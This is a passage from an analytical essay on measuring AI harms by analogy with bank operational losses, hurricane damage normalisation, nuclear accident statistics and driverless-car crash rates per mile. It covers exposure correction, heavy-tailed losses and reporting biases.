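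In this version Z follows a normal distribution, which the authors consider inadequate for the worst years. With a normal Z, the chance that frequency and severity are both extreme becomes negligible far enough into the tail. The authors prefer a model that links the two through a Gumbel copula, a function that makes extremes tend to occur together. At one setting they discuss, an extreme shock to frequency comes with an extreme shock to severity 59% of the time. Stress also persists from year to year in this model, and each large loss makes later ones more likely, for instance because discovering one fraud prompts an investigation that uncovers others.

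They compared the models by the average annual loss in the worst 0.005% of years. The independent model's figure was about 40% too low, and the version with a normal Z did little better at that extreme. All the data were simulated with the dependence built in, so the results show that the error can be large if losses behave this way, but not how large it is for any real bank.

In the UniCredit estimates, higher unemployment was associated with fewer large losses and a lighter tail, so frequency and severity moved together. A higher VIX was associated with slightly fewer large losses but a heavier tail. The direction of the dependence between frequency and severity apparently varies by driver, so a single stress factor that always pushes both the same way would misrepresent this bank.

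For AI harms, a hidden driver creates a problem that the argument about volume does not solve. Organised criminals might take up AI tools on a large scale while capability grows, for reasons that have little to do with capability, making frauds both more frequent and larger. A regression with capability as its only covariate would then attribute the larger frauds to capability, even if the analyst had correctly ruled out independent growth in use as the explanation. Including an unobserved factor such as Z would reflect the uncertainty better. But all the losses in a period share one value of Z, so ten thousand losses over five one-year periods would provide only five observations of it.

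## Hurricanes and nuclear accidents: correcting for exposure

Records of AI losses cover only a few years, while records of US hurricane losses go back to 1900 and those of nuclear accident losses to 1946. Exposure grew enormously in both cases, and researchers who correct for it still disagree about whether the underlying risk has changed.

### Past storms at today's values

Hurricane damage in the continental United States has increased significantly since 1900, even after adjusting for inflation. But the hurricanes that reach land show no significant trend in frequency or intensity, according to *Continental U.S. Hurricane Landfall Frequency and Associated Damage* (Klotzbach, Bowen and colleagues, 2018). The obvious explanation is that far more property now stands near the coast. Florida's population grew to about 41 times its 1900 size by 2020, while the country's grew to 4.3 times its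 1900 size, according to *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022* (Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock, 2024).

Normalisation corrects for this growth by estimating what each past storm would cost if it struck today. Weinkle and colleagues (2018), in *Normalized hurricane damage in the continental United States 1900–2017*, did this for 197 hurricanes with the formula

normalised loss = loss at the time × I × W × P

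where I is the rise in prices since the storm, W is the rise in real wealth per person across the country, and P is the growth in population of the counties that the storm hit. Hurricane Frederic caused $2.3 billion of damage in 1979. Prices have since risen by a factor of 2.806, wealth per person by 1.723 and the local population by 1.423, so the normalised loss is $15.8 billion in 2018 dollars. A second version of the formula counts homes instead of people and gives $18.6 billion.

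Normalised losses totalled about $2 trillion over the 118 years, an average of $16.7 billion a year, with no significant trend. They were high early in the twentieth century, low in the 1970s and 1980s, and high again after 2000. A record that began in 1970 would therefore probably show a rise. The lists of AI incidents cover less time than any of these swings.

The storm with the highest normalised cost struck Miami in 1926 and did $105 million of damage at the time. Successive normalisations put its cost at $75 billion in 1995, $157 billion in 2005 and $236 billion in 2017. The estimates rose because Miami grew. The county had about 100,000 people in 1926 and 2.7 million in 2017.

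### Area instead of dollars

Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen (2019), in *Normalized US hurricane damage estimates using area of total destruction, 1900-2018*, asked how large an area a storm would have had to destroy completely to cause the recorded loss. According to a news report on e-mc2.gr, Hurricane Irma caused $50 billion of damage in 2017, which was 23% of the wealth in the surrounding 10,000 square kilometres, so its area of total destruction was 2,300 square kilometres.

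Both methods start from D/A, the share of local wealth that the storm destroyed, where D is the loss and A is the wealth near the storm when it struck. They define the affected area somewhat differently. Weinkle and colleagues in effect multiply the share by the area's current wealth, and Grinsted and colleagues multiply it by 10,000 square kilometres.

Suppose two storms each destroyed a tenth of the wealth in the surrounding 10,000 square kilometres, one in a place now worth $1 trillion and the other in farmland now worth $20 billion. Their normalised losses are $100 billion and $2 billion, but the area of total destruction is 1,000 square kilometres for both. An insurer estimating the cost of a repeat needs the dollar figure. Area is probably the better measure of whether storms have become more destructive, because it depends less on whether a storm happened to hit a place that later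 became a city. *Hurricanes really are becoming more destructive*, in Popular Science, reports that Katrina (2005) and Harvey (2017) rank highest by area, at over 5,000 square kilometres each. Miami 1926 ranks highest by dollar losses, by a wide margin.

By this measure, the most damaging hurricanes have become much more frequent. The report on e-mc2.gr gives the increase as 330% per century, and the Los Angeles Times article *Hurricanes that cause major destruction are becoming more frequent, study says* (2019) says such storms hit three times as often as a century ago. Grinsted and colleagues attribute the trend to global warming.

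### Total damage and the largest storms

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different quantities. Weinkle and colleagues looked for a trend in total damage, while Grinsted and colleagues counted the largest events. They argue that doing the same with older normalised records also reveals a trend.

Totals are a poor guide to trends when a few events dominate them. Three storms, in 1900, 1915 and 1926, account for a quarter of the normalised damage in Weinkle and colleagues' data. But eight of the 20 costliest storms in the same data struck between 2000 and 2017. An even spread over the 118 years would put about three in that period. If storms struck independently and at a constant rate, the chance of eight or more would be under 1%. That figure overstates the evidence for a trend, because four of the eight struck in two seasons, 2004 and 2005, and anyone who picks 2000 as the dividing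 line already knows about the storms that followed.

Willoughby and colleagues found very different trends depending on which data they used and how they grouped it. Most of their estimates use a loss series from the insurance manager ICAT, which they extended to 2022.

| Measure of damage since 1900 | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Five-year totals, not normalised | +9.19% |
| Five-year totals, normalised, extended ICAT data | +1.06% (p = 0.059) |
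| Five-year totals, normalised, Weinkle data | +0.66% (p = 0.23) |
| Individual storms, normalised, extended ICAT data | −1.06% |

The last row shows a decline in damage from the typical storm, which Willoughby and colleagues consider spurious. The records contain about six damaging storms per five years before 1940 and 13 afterwards, and the increase seems to be mainly because officials used to miss small storms. This trend depends on the average logarithm of damage, which falls when more small storms are added to the later record. Adding them hardly affects total damage, because the 20 largest of the 275 storms caused about two-thirds of it, so the typical loss can fall while the total rises.

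Better recording can also create a false increase in the number of events. In a blog exchange that Pielke (2013) describes, Grinsted had already found a strong trend in the frequency of "extreme" normalised losses, but no such clear trend in yearly totals. Pielke, who is also one of Weinkle's co-authors, objected that Grinsted had counted 205 of the 217 events in the dataset. A count that includes nearly every event is highly sensitive to small storms missing from the record, much more so than a count of the top 20.

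Even a real increase may not come from global warming. The Atlantic appears to alternate between warm phases, which favour hurricanes, and cool ones, each lasting decades, though researchers dispute the cause and even the existence of this cycle. Willoughby and colleagues compared only the warm phases. Ten of the 20 most damaging storms struck in the 23 warm years from 2000, and eight in the 44 warm years of the twentieth century, so the yearly rate more than doubled. They note that Grinsted and colleagues did not separate warming from this cycle, which is a shared driver in the sense used for AI harms. Their own comparison includes only one warm phase from the twenty-first century.

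### A change in the records

Grinsted and colleagues also used the ICAT series, and Pielke argues that using it invalidates their result. He says ICAT joined his team's older figures to a government dataset that starts in 1980 and counts more kinds of loss. He estimates that this inflates losses after 1980 by about 33% relative to those before 1940. In *we found an excel file online*, he adds that the series contains 247 loss estimates for 1900–2017 where the official record has 197, and that nobody knows where the extra 50 came from.

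According to Pielke, the journal that published Grinsted's paper sent his criticism to three reviewers. One thought the newer figures were much more accurate but harder to compare with older ones. Another replied that Grinsted and colleagues had repeated their analysis on two other datasets, including Weinkle's. Pielke has since made his case in a formal paper, *Do Not Use the ICAT Hurricane Loss "Dataset"*. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2025) published a reply to it.

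Willoughby and colleagues had also found faults in Weinkle's data. Thirty-nine storms had a normalised loss but no original loss, because Weinkle's team had filled the gaps with the median for similar storms. Weinkle's figures for three recent hurricanes were also well below the National Hurricane Center's best estimates: $82 billion against $125 billion for Katrina, $60 billion against $125 billion for Harvey, and $35 billion against $50 billion for Irma.

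The rule used for bank losses gives an estimate of the possible error. Inflating power-law losses by a factor of k multiplies the number above a fixed threshold by k^(1/ξ). Willoughby and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.43 to the 20 largest storms, so 1/ξ is 1.43 and ξ is about 0.7. An upward bias of 33% would make large losses appear 1.33^1.43 ≈ 1.5 times as frequent. If recent losses were too high by two-thirds, roughly the average gap for the three hurricanes, large losses would appear about twice as frequent. The choice of data could therefore explain much of a tripling, but probably not all of it. When Willoughby and colleagues repeated their count of the largest storms with Weinkle's data, the recent excess remained significant for the top 15 to the top 40, but not for the top 10.

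### Does damage grow in proportion to exposure?

Both methods assume that twice as much property means twice as much damage from the same storm. James Done and colleagues (2015) object that nobody has verified such relationships.

The assumption can fail, as it does for Galveston, Texas, an island city devastated by hurricanes in 1900 and 1915. Normalisation scales up the losses by population growth across the whole area, including Houston's county, which has grown 64-fold since 1900. Galveston itself grew by only 26% between 1900 and 2010, and it built a seawall after the first storm. Willoughby and colleagues therefore doubt the resulting figures of $172 billion and $121 billion, but keep them for consistency with earlier work. Since both storms come early in the record, overstating their losses hides an upward trend.

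The Miami estimate is better supported. Hurricane Andrew did about $20 billion of damage in 1992, after landing 30 kilometres south of the city. A newspaper at the time shifted Andrew's pattern of destruction north over the actual buildings and calculated that a landfall where the 1926 storm struck would have cost $62 billion. Willoughby and colleagues scaled this up in line with the growth of the national economy, to $315 billion in 2018. Andrew was more intense than the 1926 storm but much smaller, so $236 billion for the 1926 storm seems reasonable.

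A small departure from proportionality between damage and exposure is enough to change the conclusion. If damage grows as exposure raised to the power η, normalisation is correct only when η = 1. When exposure has grown by a factor g since a storm, normalisation multiplies the loss by g instead of g^η, which overstates it by a factor of g^(1−η). With η = 0.8 and a 27-fold increase in population, the normalised Miami loss is 1.9 times too high and the correct figure would be about $122 billion, while recent losses barely change because g is close to 1 for them.

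If η is below 1, normalized damage would fall even if storms stayed equally strong, at a rate of (1 − η) times the growth rate of exposure. Florida's population grew by about 3.4% a year, so η = 0.8 would produce a false decline of 0.7% a year, as large as the trend in Weinkle's data. A value above 1 would produce a false increase. Regressions of AI harm that fix the coefficient on usage at 1 risk the same error, and it could be larger because AI usage has been growing far faster than 3.4% a year.

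### Better buildings

Normalisation also assumes that a storm would destroy the same share of property today as it did when it struck. Damage depends on the strength of the storm, the vulnerability of buildings and the amount of property, but normalisation adjusts only for the amount of property. If building codes halve the share of property that a given storm destroys, later storms will have half the normalised loss of identical earlier ones. A flat trend in normalised losses could therefore mean that nothing has changed, or that storms have become twice as destructive while buildings have become half as vulnerable. If buildings have become less vulnerable, normalised losses also overstate what the old storms would cost today.

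Weinkle and colleagues reasoned that if buildings had become stronger, normalised losses would have drifted below the trend in landfalls. They found no such drift over any period they examined, and concluded that biases are absent or, more likely, cancel each other out. They also think researchers should look for climate trends in climate data, not in losses.

The check is sensible but not very powerful. Only 70 of the 206 landfalls in the record were major hurricanes. If major hurricanes occur independently, their number could rise by as much as 60% from the first half of the record to the second without the change being statistically significant. Losses vary even more than landfalls, so a moderate improvement in buildings could offset a moderate worsening of storms without either being detected. Measuring vulnerability directly would be better. Baker (2025) found that estimates of past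 losses were markedly better when they used data on exposure and vulnerability as well as on storms.

Building codes may also change the shape of the loss distribution. Willoughby and colleagues estimate that wind caused 27% of normalised damage, and storm surge and flooding 63%. Stronger roofs do little against a surge and may fail in the most violent winds. If so, they would prevent many moderate losses but few extreme ones, leaving a heavier tail. In AI, safeguards that stop routine misuse but not a determined attacker could have the same effect.

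### Fewer accidents per reactor

Nuclear accidents may be a real example of this pattern. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities between 1946 and 2014, compared with 102 in earlier studies. They included any unintentional event that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. Each accident's cost covers property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death, all in 2013 dollars. For most of the analysis they kept only accidents above $20 million, because smaller ones often go unnoticed or unreported.

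They measured exposure by the number of reactors in operation, which rose steeply until 1990 and then levelled off. They fitted a Poisson regression of yearly accidents on time, with the number of reactors as the offset. The fitted rate was about 1.6 accidents per 100 reactor-years in 1970 and fell by nearly 5% a year, to about 0.2 in 2014.

Separate regressions for the periods before and after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 fit better than a single regression. Neither has a significant slope, but the accident rate drops from about 1 per 100 reactor-years in the first period to 0.4 in the second. The improvement therefore looks more like a step than a steady decline, and a forecast that extended the steady decline would probably be too optimistic. Wheatley and colleagues put the current rate at 0.2 to 0.3 per 100 reactor-years, or about one accident a year worldwide, although the average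 since 1990 was slightly higher, at 0.34.

The rate since 1980 also differs by region, at 0.74 per 100 reactor-years in North America and 0.25 in Western Europe. North American plants may really have about three times the accident rate, but the dataset relies partly on newspapers and reports in English, so uneven reporting could explain some of the gap.

### Smaller typical losses, heavier tail

The sizes of losses changed around 1980, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

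| Accidents above $20 million | Before 1980 | 1980–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 44 | 59 |
| Median loss | $283 million | $77 million |
| Largest loss | $8.2 billion (Rocky Flats, 1957) | $166 billion (Fukushima, 2011) |

A test of whether both groups come from the same distribution gives p = 0.015. There was no similar change after Chernobyl. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that Three Mile Island led the industry both to improve safety and to report more small accidents. More reporting would help to explain the lower median but not the heavier tail, since extra small losses make a tail look lighter. It would also mean that the true accident rate fell by more than the recorded rate.

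They describe the earlier losses as falling off exponentially, which seems too strong. In an exponential distribution with that median, a loss as large as the one at Rocky Flats would occur about once in two billion accidents. The test also compares whole distributions, and much of its evidence therefore comes from ordinary accidents rather than the tail.

The paper's list of the 15 largest losses allows a rough check of the tail. For losses above $1.33 billion, the Hill estimator gives a ξ of about 0.8 for the ten before 1980 and about 2.7 for the four since. If both tails followed the same power law, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50, or one time in ten if Fukushima is excluded. The tail probably did become heavier, but only four accidents support this conclusion.

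Wheatley and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution, the power law (x/u)^(−α) above a threshold u, to the losses since 1980. The shape parameter is the inverse of the exponent, ξ = 1/α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. They estimate α at about 0.55 (ξ ≈ 1.8). For the five largest losses, α is 0.4 (ξ = 2.5). Both values imply an infinite mean. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

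### The next record

In a Pareto distribution, the median size of a record-breaking accident is 2^ξ times the old record. With ξ = 1.8, the accident that surpasses Fukushima would have a median cost 3.5 times Fukushima's, or about $590 billion. With ξ = 2.5, the median would be 5.7 times Fukushima's cost, or $940 billion. For hurricanes, where ξ is about 0.7, the median new record would be only 1.6 times the old one.

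The new record also has a one-in-ten chance of being more than 10^ξ times the old one, which is about $11 trillion with ξ = 1.8 and $52 trillion with ξ = 2.5. Wheatley and colleagues consider losses of tens of trillions conceivable if an accident made New York or Zurich uninhabitable. But no data support the curve at such sizes, and losses must have some upper limit.

The expected annual loss depends largely on the assumed maximum cost of a single accident. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the models give an average of about $1.5 billion a year. A maximum ten times as high gives $4–5 billion, and one a hundred times as high gives $11–20 billion. Any statement about the average cost of nuclear accidents therefore depends on a maximum that cannot be estimated from past losses.

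The paper's best-known forecast is a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The forecast uses the highest of three accident rates and the heavier of two tails, which together give a yearly probability of 1.3%. With the lowest rate and the lighter tail, the yearly probability is 0.54%, and the chance of such an accident reaches 50% after about 130 years. Wheatley and colleagues describe the uncertainty as tremendous.

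### Objections to the nuclear estimates

Engineers usually assess nuclear risk from the bottom up, by listing the ways a plant could fail and estimating the probability of each. Statistical studies of past accidents have almost always found higher risks. Specialists in the engineering method reply that their assessments often cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, so the two figures measure different things. Wheatley and colleagues report both this defence and the need for more comprehensive assessments.

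Other experts doubt that past accidents can be combined, because every reactor is different and the industry changes after each disaster. Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators for individual plants, and Fukushima is leading to designs that can cool a reactor for long periods without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns even though the firms they insure also learn from their losses. They also tested for changes over time instead of assuming there were none. This is a good answer for the accident rate, which they could estimate separately for different periods, but a weaker one for the largest losses, which are too few to divide by period.

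Converting deaths, evacuations and clean-up into dollars is contentious too, as they acknowledge. The alternative was the International Atomic Energy Agency's seven-level severity scale, but only 72 of the 174 accidents had a score. The scores also fit the losses poorly. Fukushima would have needed a level between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

The most doubtful estimate by Wheatley and colleagues is the value of 0.4 for α. With a standard error of 0.19, it is statistically indistinguishable from 0.55. They support it with evidence that the worst accidents are "dragon-kings", events too large to belong to the same distribution as the rest, perhaps because a runaway process amplifies them. In the data on released radiation, four accidents form a cluster well above the others, and a model with a separate group for them fits significantly better (p = 0.04). The corresponding test for financial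 losses gives p-values of around 0.1. Two of the four accidents with the largest releases, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, cost less than $3 billion each, so an extreme release need not mean an extreme loss. Wheatley and colleagues accept that the sample is too small to describe a separate regime of losses, and use a second Pareto distribution for the top of the range.

### When a lower rate is not enough

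If the distribution of losses stays the same, halving the accident rate halves the frequency of catastrophes too. This no longer holds if the tail becomes heavier. Suppose that the rate per reactor falls by a factor r while α falls from α₀ to α₁. The frequency of accidents above x then changes by a factor of

(1/r) × (x/u)^(α₀ − α₁)

In an invented case, accidents become four times rarer and α falls from 1 to 0.55. The two changes cancel at 22 times the threshold u, or about $440 million when u is $20 million. Accidents smaller than that become rarer, but those above $20 billion become nearly six times as frequent per reactor. Almost all the accidents a regulator sees in a given decade would be the smaller ones, which had become rarer. Similarly, an AI developer could truthfully report fewer incidents per million conversations while the chance of a very large one was rising.

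## Driverless cars: harm per mile

Driverless cars are an exception to the general lack of exposure data for AI, largely because of California's reporting rules. Every company that tests such cars on the state's public roads must report any collision within ten days and report each year how many miles its cars drove themselves. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has collected crash reports nationwide since 2021 but does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo, the dominant operator, publishes its mileage voluntarily, while other companies release little or nothing.

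We can use these records to check how well a list of incidents reported in the press tracks the real number of harms, and to see what remains uncertain about capability once exposure is known.

### Press reports and mandatory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with 793 collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Over the 85 months in which the two series overlap, their correlation is 0.123, so one explains about 1.5% of the variance in the other. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so either the dates or the count must be wrong.) Allowing for a delay of up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which is still not significant.

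The paper also sorts each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level of incidents and their recent slope. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Part of this disagreement comes from the method. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put those months in a separate phase that the DMV series never enters. The two series could therefore have agreed in at most 39 months (46%), and they agreed in 13 of those. They also cover different events. The database entries come from several states and include incidents with Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, and one with the navigation app Waze during a wildfire.

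In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, dragged a pedestrian, and the company stopped operating. Cruise's collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, the average for the next six months rose slightly because press coverage had surged. The increase was not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the database would not have seen that Cruise's entire fleet had stopped driving.

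### Flat counts and growing mileage

Mileage data cover the 48 months from December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the database recorded 39 incidents and the DMV recorded 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly incident count was essentially flat. Incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, but the decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in deployment, not growing risk, explains the counts.

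I don't think this follows. If harm per mile had stayed constant while mileage grew, the count would have risen too. It was flat, so something must have offset the extra miles, perhaps safer cars or less press interest in each crash. The evidence that incidents per mile fell is also weak. A p-value of 0.274 implies a 95% interval for the trend of roughly −0.065 to +0.019 a month. Over the four years, that is consistent with anything from a fall of 3.0 incidents per million miles to a rise of 0.9, compared with an average of 1.67.

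The count did grow over the longer period. A negative binomial regression on all 128 months gives an increase of 44% every 37 months (95% interval 11% to 87%), or about 3.5-fold overall. Deployment is a more plausible explanation here, since the paper estimates that it grew roughly a hundredfold. But nobody can test this with a mileage offset, because the mileage series starts only in December 2020.

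If deployment did grow a hundredfold, recorded incidents per mile must have fallen by more than 95%. Some of this fall is probably because incidents became less likely to be reported to the database. In 2016 a collision between a Waymo car and a bus was novel enough to be added. In 2024 companies sent the federal regulator hundreds of crash reports, but the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month.

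The mileage data are also flawed. The incidents come from several states, but the miles come only from California, and even there many seem to be missing. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), quote Waymo's own figures of 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. The DMV series never exceeds 1.05 million miles a month for all companies combined, or at most 12.6 million a year, probably because the annual reports cover testing and omit much of the driving with paying passengers. Since more miles are missing at the end of the period than at the start, the true rate probably fell faster than the estimate. A better test would divide California's mandatory collision reports by the mileage of the same cars.

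### Disengagements per mile

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use events and miles from the same fleets. Their data cover 479 disengagements by four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, typically because a test driver takes over, and usually without a collision. For each company, they fit a Poisson regression of monthly disengagements on time, with miles as the offset, so a negative slope means that disengagements per mile are falling.

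| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Change per month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo has the most events and the lowest rate, about a seventh of Zoox's. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved per mile. Waymo's slope is negative too, but its monthly figures vary about twice as much as a Poisson model predicts. When Pan and colleagues widened the standard error to reflect this, they could no longer distinguish the slope from zero. They recommend that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

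If a company leaves out the same share of its miles every month, its rate is too high throughout but the slope is correct. Missing miles would create a false decline only if the recorded share rose over time. Cruise's fitted rate fell by about 80% over the two years, so its recorded share would have had to rise fivefold to produce the whole decline, which is hard to believe. For Waymo, a rise of about 60% would be enough to produce the whole decline.

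Counting events is a bigger problem, because a person often decides when a disengagement occurs. A company can lower its rate by telling test drivers to intervene less, and a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts doesn't count as a disengagement. Changes in routes or in the mix of vehicles could also explain part of the trend. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

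### Crashes compared with human drivers

Driverless car crashes are usually compared with human drivers' crashes, but the comparison is difficult because companies and people report such different things. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact with a driverless car. People fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of crashes with injuries.

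Teoh and colleagues began with 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 that companies had reported to NHTSA. They removed those that happened off public roads, did not involve a real crash or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, including 64 that involved a Waymo car without a human driver.

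The result depends on which Waymo crashes are judged comparable to police-reported crashes of human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo looks nearly twice as dangerous on the raw figures. Counting only the 64 comparable crashes, Waymo's rate is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%). The judgement is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raised Waymo's rate. Only 68% of the crashes they considered clearly reportable had any recorded police involvement, which also suggests that their criteria for including a crash were not too strict.

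Human drivers also use older cars on average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the driving population as a whole and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

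Without mileage from the other operators, outsiders cannot tell how often their vehicles crash, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. It assumes that other drivers rear-end a car in proportion to how much it is on the road. The number of times the car rear-ends someone, divided by the number of times it is rear-ended, then measures how prone it is to causing such crashes. The ratio is 1 for human drivers and 0.12 for driverless cars (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). With Waymo excluded, it is 0.14, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

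If driverless cars braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often, the method would make them look safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The interval around this estimate just includes no difference, but there is no sign of the large excess of rear-end crashes that would undermine Jang's result.

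### Severe crashes

Incident databases are little help in measuring severity. Abraham and colleagues weighted each of their 75 incidents from 1 for negligible harm to 50 for severe, but the field they used rates impact on national security rather than physical injury. The lowest two levels contain 96% of the incidents and the highest contains none, although the incidents include the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. One of the three incidents rated "substantial" was about allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software.

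The weighted series rises slightly (p = 0.078), and the paper suggests that incidents may be becoming more serious. I put no weight on this, because rating the two early deaths as severe would lower the trend, perhaps enough to reverse it.

Crash records are more useful. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer known-injury crashes per mile than human drivers (95% interval 68% to 89%). Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer, there was a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

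The company's own figures cover more miles. Waymo says its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by June 2026. For each type of crash, it publishes the percentage reduction and the number avoided, which it puts at 841 for injury crashes. Together these figures imply about 185 crashes with any injury, 78 in which an airbag deployed and three with a serious or fatal injury.

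| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.68 | 3.8 | 82% (79% to 84%) |
| Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.6 | 82% (78% to 86%) |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.011 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The intervals here allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. For crashes causing any injury, both rates are about two and a half times those from IIHS, probably because Waymo's researchers include more minor injuries and add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figure. The two reductions are still close, at 82% and 81%. The reporting standard affects the rates much more than their ratio, provided that the Waymo and human rates use the same standard.

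The figure for serious injuries is based on three crashes. In the edition that ran to March 2026, Waymo reported a 94% reduction, which also implies three crashes. The reduction rose to 95% because Waymo's cars drove 51 million more miles without another such crash. One more would have lowered the figure to 93%.

About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes are serious (3 of 185), compared with 5.7% for human drivers. If the true shares were equal, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes among 185 would be under 1%. In nuclear power, by contrast, accidents became rarer but the tail of their severity distribution became heavier. However, the Waymo crashes happened separately, on ordinary days. A software fault could affect every car in a fleet at once, and miles driven without such a fault provide little evidence of how bad one could be.

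Driverless crashes cause fewer injuries partly because some of the cars are empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the comparable IIHS crashes had nobody inside. In Jang's data on more severe driverless crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes when the car was occupied and 14% when it was empty. The figure for crashes with human drivers was 66%. Jang calculates that occupancy accounts for about 42% of the overall gap between driverless and human crashes. If the empty cars in the IIHS sample had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would shrink from 81% to roughly 74%.

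Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. An empty car injures fewer people, and Teoh and colleagues accept that this may benefit the public, unless robotaxis add traffic. But fewer injuries for this reason aren't evidence that the software drives better.

Some other measures of severity are worse, such as whether a vehicle was towed. A tow usually indicates a bad crash, but operators also tow driverless cars that can't restart after a trivial bump. In the federal reports, Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the driverless car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle needed one. Backing crashes appear ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers when any tow qualifies a crash as severe, but none count as severe if the other vehicle must have been towed.

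### Roads, cities and rules

The risk of driving a mile on a quiet street differs from the risk on a fast road. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The study excluded freeways for both groups, but a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. No mileage by speed limit exists for either group, so nobody can say how much of the gap between Waymo and human drivers is explained by the roads they use. The difference in roads probably matters most for serious injuries, which depend heavily on speed.

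Differences between cities are easier to correct for. The human crash rate in the IIHS study is 4.63 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco, and Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix. If human drivers had driven the same number of miles in each city as Waymo, they would have had about 192 crashes, compared with Waymo's 64. This is a 67% reduction, almost the same as the 68% without the correction.

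The mix of cities matters more for trends. Between April and June 2026, Phoenix accounted for only 23% of Waymo's new miles, while Los Angeles and San Francisco had 30% each and Austin 10%. Excluding Atlanta, which Waymo entered later, this shift in mix alone would have raised the company's overall crash rate by about a fifth if each city's rate had stayed at its 2021–2024 level. Nearly all of that increase comes from Austin, whose rate is based on two crashes. An analyst who saw only the overall rate could mistake the effect of expanding into a new city for worse driving.

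The mix of companies also changes. IIHS counted 105 police-reportable crashes among driverless Waymo and Cruise cars. Cruise had 41 of them, including 38 in 2023, and stopped operating that October. Its mileage is unpublished, so we can't tell whether its crash rate was higher than Waymo's. If it was, the industry's average improved when Cruise left, even if no car became safer.

Reporting rules can have a larger effect than any of these. In June 2025 NHTSA introduced a minimum level of property damage for crash reports, similar to the one for human drivers. IIHS researchers judged that 78% of the crashes in their sample were too minor for a reasonable person to report. If the new rule excluded all such crashes, the federal count would fall by more than three-quarters even if the number of actual crashes stayed the same. Counts of serious injuries are less sensitive to the threshold, and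 Waymo (2025) refocused its public data on the most severe outcomes that same month.

### Did newer software reduce crashes?

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but this comparison doesn't show that they have become safer as the software improved. Their rate of police-reportable crashes fell 33%, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. If the mix of cities had stayed the same as in 2023, the drop would have been 38%. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the 95% interval for the unadjusted change runs from a fall of 62% to a rise of 18%.

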